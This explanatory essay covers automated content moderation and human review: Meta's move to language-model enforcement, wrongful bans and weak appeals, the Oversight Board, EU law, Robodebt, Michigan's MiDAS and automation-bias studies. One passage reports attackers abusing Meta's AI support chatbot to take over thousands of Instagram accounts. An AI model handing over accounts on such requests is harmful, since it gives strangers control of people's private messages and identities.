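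On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement over the next few years. It would deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and it would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) explains that the new tools use large language models. In an early test, the tools caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised that people would still play a key part in the most serious decisions, including appeals against account bans.

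By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company wanted to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting that Wallace cites. Some employees complained that the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts and that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

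On 21 July the New York Times reported several wrongful bans, including Rodney's. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for alleged fraud and deception, but it never identified the offending post, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram* (2026). Hanson appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told her it would permanently delete all her information.

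A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. He said Meta was committed to making fewer enforcement mistakes and helping people protect their accounts, and that "AI is delivering on both".

If Roberts is right about the older tools, the five bans are not evidence against the new ones. Five cases from people who complained to a newspaper also could not establish an error rate for any tool. But the older tools were still banning people in March, when Hanson lost her accounts, and better new tools do not help the users whom the old ones banned.

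The 13% is harder to assess. It comes from Meta's internal tests, according to heise online, and "mistakes" could mean wrongful removals alone or wrongful removals and missed violations together. The difference is important. Suppose a test contains 460 real violations:

| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Innocent posts removed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 360 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
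| New tools | 396 | 64 | 110 | 174 |

The new tools in this example catch 10% more violations and make 13% fewer mistakes, just as Meta reports, but they also remove 10% more innocent posts.

It is also unclear which model Meta tested. The company had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A result for one might not apply to the other. Meta trained its moderation models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, so a test that treats such decisions as correct could score a model as accurate when it repeats the reviewers' errors.

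A good test would take random samples of accounts banned by the new tools, the old tools and human staff. Independent reviewers would judge each case without knowing who or what had banned the account, and would check for both hijacking and prohibited content. Meta would publish the numbers of wrongful bans and missed violations separately for each rule and language, with the total number of bans. Meta already checks post removals in a similar way, by sampling removed posts, sometimes giving the same post to two people, and asking a third to settle disagreements.

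Meta's published figures offer some support for what Roberts described. On Instagram, precision rose from a little over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% by mid-2026, as language models took over more of the moderation. On Facebook, nudity and sexual activity became less common during the first half of 2026, which Meta attributes to using language models to close gaps in enforcement. However, Meta measured all of this itself, and other changes may have contributed.

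A lower error rate can still leave more people wrongly banned if the number of bans grows. Suppose human staff ban one million accounts a year and 10% of the bans are wrong, which makes 100,000 wrongful bans. New tools then cut the error rate by 13%, to 8.7%. If they ban 1.5 million accounts a year, 130,500 of those bans are wrong. In this example, wrongful bans increase whenever total bans grow by more than about 15%.

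Catching 10% more violators would produce about 94,000 wrongful bans, too few to cause this. The greater risk is that a company will review far more because review is cheap. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. The wider coverage should protect many people Meta had neglected, but it will also expose many more people to mistaken enforcement.

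### Harm from false labels

Restoring an account gives back the photographs and followers but doesn't retract the accusation. Other users normally see only that a profile has vanished. The owner has to explain why, and she may not want to repeat an accusation of child exploitation even to deny it. For the owner of a children's gym, the rumour could be worse than the lost account. ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* shows that Michael Calabro, a Chicago photographer whom Meta suspended under the same label in October 2025, had to discuss the accusation on the local news to get attention.

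The platform may also have passed the accusation on to others. Meta reports suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes reports to the police. Meta says it sent more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. Many concern real abuse, and delaying them could put children in danger. But if only 0.1% named an innocent person, that would be 2,600 people in three months. Restoring an account does not withdraw a report already sent, and Meta's totals don't include a count of reports about accounts it later restored.

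A false fraud label harms the account owner by making customers distrust them. People who have paid for lessons in advance have reason to ask for a refund if they hear that Meta has banned the teacher for deception. When the page reappears a month later, it has no notice that the charge was false.

To repair this kind of harm, a platform would have to withdraw the accusation in writing, so that the user can show the withdrawal to customers or an employer. It would also have to correct any report it had sent to others and delete the violation from its own records, so that it doesn't count against the user next time. Archer at least got an apology she could show people.

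It is easier to wait until someone has checked an accusation before making it. Discord's intended procedure was to pause uploads until a person had looked at the image. That would have kept the owner of a chessboard photograph from posting pictures for a few hours or days, without accusing her of anything.

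## How appeals restore accounts, and where they fail

An appeal is usually the only affordable way to recover an account banned by mistake, because few people will sue over an Instagram account. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that automated decisions need a credible second look, with an accessible way to challenge them, an impartial review and a remedy that works. For an account ban, this requires notice of the rule and the evidence, time to appeal before deletion, a reviewer independent of the first decision, the power to restore everything, and a deadline for the answer.

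The chess teacher whose photograph of a board matched a prohibited image can explain the mistake in a sentence if the platform names the rule and shows her the photograph. If it tells her only that she broke the rules, she has to defend everything she has posted. Her explanation then has to reach someone who can reject the software's decision. A second employee who sees only the match score will probably uphold it.

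Winning an appeal does little for a teacher if the platform has already deleted her photographs, or if it restores her profile but keeps a strike that will count toward a future ban. An answer after eight months may also come too late, because her pupils will have found another teacher. An appeals process can fail in any of these ways and still look complete because it has a form, a reviewer and a written decision.

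### Meta's appeals in 2026

On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto found that Meta had shut down her 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts, one of them for her dog. According to SmarterArticles' retelling of Canadian news reports, she stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of submitting the appeal, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not let her appeal again. Meta's only explanation was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She never reached an employee, only chatbots that could not fix the problem.

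An answer to an appeal within minutes would meet any deadline, but it leaves a human reviewer almost no time to look through an account with 20 years of posts. The speed doesn't prove that software decided alone.

Camille Hanson, the English teacher whom Meta accused of fraud in March, waited a week for Meta to reject her appeal. She knew which rule she was accused of breaking, but not which post was at issue. Even if she had known, she might not have been able to use that information in her appeal. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that appeals on Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users add explanations or evidence.

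| Condition | How Meta's process measures up |
|---|---|
| Notice | Ault learned neither the rule nor the post; Hanson learned only the rule |
| Time before deletion | Users have 180 days to appeal, but a rejection ends the period early |
| Independent reviewer | Meta promised people a key part in appeals against bans, but many users saw no sign of one |
| Power to restore | Staff can restore accounts, and have done so after journalists asked |
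| Deadline | Ault had her answer in minutes and Hanson in a week |

Meta's appeals process is weakest on notice and independence. Meta rejected the appeal of Madison Archer, the beautician who had posted a video of herself with her daughter, but restored her account after a broadcaster asked about it. The video had not changed, so most likely nobody at Meta had watched it until then.

Bias is also hard to detect when Meta doesn't give reasons for its bans. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that the bans often hit queer and progressive accounts and that critics accuse the company of censorship. If Meta named the rule and the post each time, outsiders could check whether these users were losing accounts over posts that Meta tolerates from others. Critics cannot prove the charge without this information, and its absence also makes the charge hard for Meta to refute.

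### The Oversight Board's first account case

Users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board over a post but not over a lost account. In January 2026 the Board took up an account ban that Meta had referred to it, as a pilot for a wider mandate. It upheld the ban on 4 June.

The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and a third made a degrading sexual accusation against her. Meta did not review the threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, it removed only the sexual accusation. After the second, it found the threats and permanently disabled the account, which was already close to the strike limit.

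The Oversight Board agreed that threats this serious justified a permanent ban, but it criticised how Meta reached that decision. Most people in the journalist's position do not know anyone at Meta. The delay was also unfair to the account holder, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted on his violations sooner. Meta had restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. The Board suggested a read-only period, in which a user keeps the account but cannot post. A mistaken read-only period would also be much easier to reverse than a mistaken permanent ban.

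Even the Board found Meta's rules hard to follow. According to one page, a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes; according to another, after ten. Meta also has no clear framework for deciding when a single post is bad enough to end an account, so two reviewers could treat the same post differently.

More than 750 people sent the Oversight Board comments that met its terms. Many wrote that Meta had banned them for child exploitation material they had never posted, or had rejected their appeals within moments. In the Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), Levi Beers, an American whose Facebook account Meta disabled the same week the Board took the case, complained of "automated, high-impact decisions" without meaningful human review. The Board calls such reports anecdotal, and people whose appeals succeeded had less reason to write.

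The pilot could not test these complaints. Meta chose the case, the account holder sent the Board no statement, and the ban was sound, so the case could not show how Meta corrects wrongful bans.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out good practices for the whole industry instead of issuing formal recommendations to Meta. Banned users should be able to see the reasons even after they lose access, explain in writing why they think the ban is wrong, and find out what part automation played. Platforms should also publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules. The Board wrote that rerunning the same automated process with the same inputs is not an effective appeal.

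MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the decision, pointed out that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised an update once it had reviewed the Board's advice. Meta had no account to restore, and good practices do not bind it. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell writes that the Board hopes to take more account cases but does not yet have the mandate, so somebody in Ault's position still cannot bring one.

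### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, gives banned users several rights. Article 17 requires a platform to give a user its reasons for the ban, including the facts and rule it relied on and any use of automation. Article 20 requires it to let her complain free of charge for at least six months. Article 21 allows her to take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, largely at the platform's expense. She can also still go to court.

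The single line that Meta sent Ault would fall well short of Article 17 if a user in Europe received it.

Article 20 also bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. Lawyers disagree about how much those staff must do. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that people may supervise the complaint system as a whole without examining every complaint. It relies on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, under which complaint-handling "systems" must be subject to human review. On this reading, software could reject a million complaints while employees checked a sample. But the article itself is about decisions, and a recital helps to interpret a law without overriding it, so a user has a fair argument that a person must play some part in her own case. (EU data-protection law separately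 limits purely automated decisions.)

In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine certified outside bodies in eight countries. They work for one of those bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth. But their figures are the best available on what platforms do after losing a dispute.

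In March 2025, a Romanian user challenged a TikTok ban for hate speech through Appeals Centre Europe, which is free for users. According to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), its reviewers found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended restoring the post and removing the strike. TikTok reported that it had complied.

Few suspension cases reach that stage. To review one, the centre needs the last post that supposedly broke the rules. In the year to March 2026, Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%. Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the post, or they send the text of the user's profile instead. If nothing useful arrives within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, as it did in 72% of all its decisions that year. Its decisions are not binding,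 so a user who wins by default may still not get the account back.

Users may also lose their account's data while waiting for the outcome. The centre took 65 days on average, and neither Article 20 nor Article 21 expressly requires a platform to keep the data in the meantime.

Some of the people with the most to lose cannot use the centre, because it takes no disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts. Archer, the florist Ching Tan and Athenia Rodney of JuneteenthNY could not have used it even if they had lived in Europe. Eder and colleagues report that a Hungarian body also turned away users whose accounts a platform had suspended after a hack, saying there was no separate decision to challenge.

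User Rights tracks what happens after its decisions, and in 2025 the outcome matched its recommendation in 64.9% of cases overall, close to 90% of those against TikTok and around 13% of those against Meta. These rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform didn't have to change anything. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% of those against Meta. Differences between the cases may explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it. A European user's chance of getting an account back outside court seems to depend at least as much on which platform banned her as on whether she broke a rule.

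### What an overturn rate measures

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses. In the first two years of the DSA, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The share of all moderation decisions that were wrong may differ, because the overturn rate excludes decisions that nobody appealed and doesn't count mistakes that the reviewer failed to recognise.

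The earlier example of a platform with a billion accounts had 950,000 correct bans and 999,000 wrong ones. If 20% of the wrongly banned users appeal and 80% of those succeed, 159,840 accounts return and 839,160 do not. Suppose also that no rule-breaker wins an appeal. The overturn rate then depends on how many rule-breakers try:

| Rule-breakers who appeal | Total appeals | Accounts restored | Overturn rate | Share of bans that were wrong |
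|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 247,300 | 159,840 | 65% | 51% |
| 20% | 389,800 | 159,840 | 41% | 51% |
| 50% | 674,800 | 159,840 | 24% | 51% |

The overturn rate falls from 65% to 24%, even though the platform has made the same mistakes and corrected the same number of them. A company that promotes its low overturn rate may just be receiving many appeals from persistent spammers.

If every innocent user who appealed won, 199,800 accounts would be restored, but 799,200 innocent users would still be locked out because they never appealed. Doubling the share who appeal would restore 319,680 accounts, even with reviewers no better than before. A clear notice with a working link might therefore do more good than a better reviewer.

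Published rates also count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 165 million internal appeals over two years | 30% |
| Automattic | 8,288 appeals by Tumblr users, second half of 2025 | 42% |
| European Commission | Closed cases at outside bodies, first half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 2,907 disputes in which it saw the content | 59% |
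| Appeals Centre Europe | Fewer than 150 account suspensions | 35% |
| Eder and colleagues | All cases that User Rights concluded in 2025 | 84.4% |

Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, includes 865 duplicate appeals in its total. Without them, the rate would be 47%. The figure for User Rights includes cases that complainants won because the platform sent nothing. Where User Rights could do a full legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases. Appeals Centre Europe's 59% excludes default decisions, and including them would raise the rate to 88%.

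The 35% for suspensions is the only figure in the table specific to account bans. It may mean that platforms take more care over banning an account than over removing a post, or that they sent the centre mainly the cases they expected to win. As long as Meta withholds the evidence in 98% of its cases, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

### When software decides the appeal

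Meta has been moving review work from people to language models, and Constantin reported in July that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only to an AI. AI review has advantages. A model can answer in seconds, at any hour, and in languages for which the platform employs few reviewers. It applies the same standard to the last appeal of the day as to the first. Even critics of automated moderation accept that it spares people from looking at horrific material for low pay.

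However, consistency is an advantage only where the model is right. If 1,000 innocent users appeal to an independent reviewer who recognises 90% of mistakes, she restores 900 accounts. If the appeals instead go back to the model that caused the bans, and 700 of those bans resulted from something it always misreads, such as a chessboard, it will repeat those 700 mistakes. Even if it recognises 90% of the other 300, it restores only 270 accounts.

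Human reviewers disagree, which is unfair to whoever gets the harsher reviewer. But the disagreement also gives a second review some chance of catching what the first one missed.

Language is one likely source of repeated errors. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites leaked Meta documents indicating that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Meta's current models are much newer and may do better, but the paper also cites a 2025 study that found inconsistent and inaccurate training labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. If two models learn from the same bad labels, an appeal from one to the other is not an independent review, even if different companies built the models.

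York and McSherry work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, which wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly after hearing the user's side. This is one of eight recommendations. EFF also wants companies to:

- use automation to help moderators and not to replace them
- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in neglected languages and conflict zones
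- assess and publish its effects on human rights
- hold outside suppliers to the same standards

The other two recommendations are for governments, which should neither make automated moderation compulsory nor dictate how platforms design their products.

The Oversight Board is more permissive and would let AI help with appeals if the system considers the user's written explanation. It would prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a ban. Even the same model might reach a different decision when given an explanation, because it can check a new claim such as "this is a chessboard".

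An industry with revenues in the hundreds of billions can afford to have people decide appeals against permanent bans, even if it leaves appeals over single posts to software. This weakens the usual objection to EFF's position, which is cost. The Commission's figure of 165 million appeals works out to about 226,000 a day across all platforms in the EU. At five minutes each, they would keep about 2,700 reviewers busy for seven hours every day. Five minutes is too short for a difficult case, but most of those appeals concern something less serious than a lost account.

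A cheaper arrangement would let software grant an appeal on its own but require a person to refuse one. Users with obvious cases would get their accounts back in seconds, and no innocent user would have a final appeal refused by software. But anyone who learns how to write appeals that the software grants could get an account restored.

### Hijackers and the support chatbot

In spring 2026, attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that the abuse began around 17 April and lasted until early June, and that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The attackers could read private messages and act as the owner. Only accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were at risk.

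Meta wrote in its breach notice that the tool had "functioned as intended" and that a bug elsewhere had let requests through without properly checking who made them. But a channel that can hand over an account is only as safe as its identity check, whichever part of the software performs it. Meta switched off the chatbot and removed its ability to reset accounts.

In the same week, McConnell praised the assistant for making it easier to see why Meta had removed a post and how to appeal. That use is much safer than letting the assistant change who controls an account, because the worst possible error is a wrong explanation rather than giving the account to a thief.

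Recovery systems make the same two kinds of error as detectors. They can turn away the real owner, as happened to Ault, or let in an impostor. A stricter identity check lets in fewer impostors but locks out more owners who have lost their phone or old email address. A short delay can reduce the harm from both errors, and an owner who has already been locked out for a week can usually tolerate two more days. The platform could send a warning to every contact address it already holds, wait a day or two before handing over control, and let the existing owner cancel the request.

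A platform should keep a record of recent password resets and changes of address that appeal reviewers can see. If a reviewer sees that somebody changed the password an hour before the offending post, she has good reason to doubt that the owner wrote it.

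## What human review catches before a penalty takes effect

A human checkpoint holds a penalty until a person approves it, whereas an appeal comes afterward, when the accused person may already have lost customers or paid money she did not owe. In the 2010s, Australia and the American state of Michigan both removed the checkpoint from systems that recovered welfare payments. Courts and inquiries later examined both systems closely, and Michigan also published separate results for cases that staff had handled.

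### Robodebt's averaged incomes

From 2015 to 2019 Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian social security benefits, ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpayments. Its software compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink with the income on their tax records. The benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the scheme calculated fortnightly income by averaging the tax office's figures, without evidence of when the person had earned the money.

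A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| While she was on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
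|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She now has a debt of $5,850, although she reported her income accurately every fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but few recipients did. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the later inquiry, found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Many people also received benefits for only part of the year.

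Centrelink wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct the figures. If they did not respond, it could use the average, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The woman in the example would have to find old payslips to prove that she owed nothing, while Centrelink could rely on a tax record alone if she did not reply. The lawyer Joel Townsend told LSJ, in *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, that the system had in effect moved the burden of proof from Centrelink to recipients.

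Some people could not answer because of disability or distress. Centrelink was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but it marked their files inconsistently and often let the markers lapse, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It withdrew the debts and promised to refund the money, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Some people did owe money. The 2025 notice has a category for people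 whose debts, when Centrelink recalculated them without relying only on averages, were at least as large as the amount it had already recovered.

The refunds did not repair all the harm, so compensation followed. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that group members received about A$112 million in 2022 and that a court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered to share in the new settlement, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is over three times what the scheme recovered from these debts. The proposed fixed payments ranged from A$350 to A$1,750. People with psychiatric or physical injuries can seek up to A$50,000 through an individual assessment, but these payments are not expected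 to begin until mid-2028. The settlement also covers people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if the debt contributed to that death.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission also found that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

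### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. From October 2013 to August 2015, the software could also decide that a claimant had committed fraud and set the penalty.

When MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. The people who later sued said they had ten days to reply and the form did not explain why they were suspected, according to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. One yes-or-no question asked whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to return the form, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 appeals court opinion. The person then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

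The four people in that case had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency flagged them. Someone who has found a job and moved may never see the agency's letter, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud.

The penalty was four times the disputed amount, the highest in the country. A person accused of fraudulently claiming $1,000 would owe $5,000: the original sum plus a $4,000 penalty. Government Technology reports that the state collected these debts by taking money from wages and seizing tax refunds.

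In 2017 Michigan finished reviewing the unemployment fraud findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone, or about 34,000. An earlier count of 22,427 cases put the error rate at 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017).

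These percentages measure wrongful findings of fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, residents had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so they might still owe the original sum. But the penalty, which makes up 80% of the bill in the example, depended entirely on a finding of intent that the software had based on a form or the lack of one.

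The state began refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people could share in it (Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*), an average of less than $6,700 each before any costs. The Associated Press had counted at least 20,000 people wrongly accused, so most got nothing from this settlement. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) attributes the smaller group to a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court.

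Michigan offered appeals in as many as five stages, ending in a state court. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. But the appeals court ruled in 2023 that two supervisors were immune from the four remaining claims. The four people who made those claims had received notices months or years before the state took any money, and could have appealed in that time. Few people use even a generous appeals procedure if they never receive the accusation or don't understand it.

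### Cases that also went to an investigator

Another 22,589 Michigan cases provide a rough test of whether adding a person would have been enough. In these cases, the computer started the process and then referred the case to an investigator. The state later reversed 44% of the fraud findings, about half the reversal rate for findings the computer made alone.

The investigators may deserve some credit for the difference, but the agency did not assign them cases at random, so they may have received stronger ones. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so its figures leave out any mistaken flags that investigators rejected. Even so, almost 10,000 wrongful findings got past a human check.

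About halfway through its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 fraud determinations in cases with staff involvement. Averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter caused 72% of these mistakes, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If someone worked in January and claimed benefits in March, the average made it look as though she had worked in March too. Robodebt made nearly the same error.

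An investigator who saw only the average would probably reach the same conclusion as the computer. A reviewer of the Australian example could likewise divide $26,000 by 26, get $1,000, and approve the debt. Because the arithmetic is correct, the reviewer can catch the error only by knowing which weeks the person worked or that the law does not allow the agency to guess.

In Michigan, 15% of those reversals followed contact with the claimant that produced new information. Another 7.5% relied on information that reached the agency after its original decision. The review also changed the burden of proof. The agency reversed findings based on average wages unless the employer supplied week-by-week figures. Some reversals therefore mean that the agency could not prove fraud, not that it found the claimant innocent.

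Michigan turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and said a person reviewed every case the software flagged. Michigan Public (2016) reported that many people involved in the process doubted this, and that John Philo of the Sugar Law Center said the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically. These doubts are hard to settle from outside, because a nominal review, in which someone approves whatever the software proposes, produces the same paperwork as a real one.

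Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override certain systems. A regulator can see that a company has appointed and trained a reviewer, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that this is poor evidence that she can override the system in practice. The share of flags that reviewers reject would be more informative. If staff had rejected only 1% of MiDAS's flags when most of its fraud findings were wrong, that rate alone would have shown that the review procedure was failing.

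Some reviewers in Australia caught the error. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia. But each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The scheme continued until 2019, and the software could still make the same mistake about everyone else.

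Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) address this gap. The commission recommended that the agency send tribunal cases raising important legal questions to senior officials, and that managers have a process for responding to frontline staff. It also recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and consider giving a body the power to audit them. An auditor could have exposed the problem by checking how many recipients earned the same amount every fortnight, without reviewing individual files.

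### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should reject it. Much of the best experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can take a scan whose correct diagnosis they know and show a clinician a wrong suggestion about it.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in its field.

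A smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, is closer to the problem of false accusations. Nine readers read 20 brain scans with and without AI help. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. The study measured how often readers still rated these scans as unremarkable.

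| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right → AI wrong | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI → false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it removed the effect only in the second. That result comes from 30 readings by the most experienced group, too few to show that experts are unaffected. The mammography figures may also overstate the danger in ordinary practice, because the suggestions were simulated and 30% of the later ones were wrong.

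Bauer cites a third experiment, a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which the same people work under both conditions. Forty clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans of 200 ligaments, with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. (The same percentage in the mammography study is a coincidence.)

The 45.5% is a share of errors, and the clinicians performed better overall with AI than without it. If AI reduced a group's errors from 100 to 66, and 30 of those 66 came from following the AI, automation bias would account for 45.5% of the remaining errors even though the group made fewer in total. The AI prevented many mistakes that the clinicians would have made alone, but also caused some that they would have avoided.

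Warning reviewers that a system makes mistakes does not reliably stop them from deferring to it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

Explanations from the software may not help either. In a study of hospital clinicians in 13 American states, researchers showed 572 participants nine written cases, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some of the AI models were systematically biased. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that these models made the clinicians less accurate, and that marking the parts of the image the AI based its answer on did not reduce the loss of accuracy.

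None of these experiments involved welfare investigators or content moderators. A doctor reading a scan has long training in that task and usually expects to be held responsible for the result. Someone who checks fraud flags may have less training and expect less accountability, which suggests she would rely on the software more. But she may also distrust it after seeing it fail every day, so the medical percentages should not be applied to her work.

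### When the software does better alone

A reviewer can also reject correct output from the software. Vaccaro and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies comparing people, AI, and the two together. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing* that the combinations performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, and there were gains in tasks that involved creating something.

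People and AI together did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when the software is poor, as it was in Michigan, and may reduce accuracy when it is good. If Meta is right that its new moderation tools make fewer mistakes than its staff, having staff check each decision could make the results worse.

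*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes a small clinical experiment in which twenty people scanned the same five patients' thyroid glands with ultrasound and decided whether each patient needed a biopsy. They were right 69.8% of the time before seeing the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. The AI's accuracy depended heavily on who held the probe, ranging from 40% to 100%. With only five patients, the experiment can't rule out a real benefit from seeing the AI's result.

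Accuracy is an incomplete measure for penalties, however, because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose software flags 1,000 accounts, of which 900 broke a rule and 100 did not. A reviewer can only cancel penalties, and she recognises 60 of the innocent accounts but also lets off 90 guilty ones by mistake:

| | Innocent accounts penalised | Guilty accounts released | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
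| Software alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Software and reviewer | 40 | 90 | 130 |

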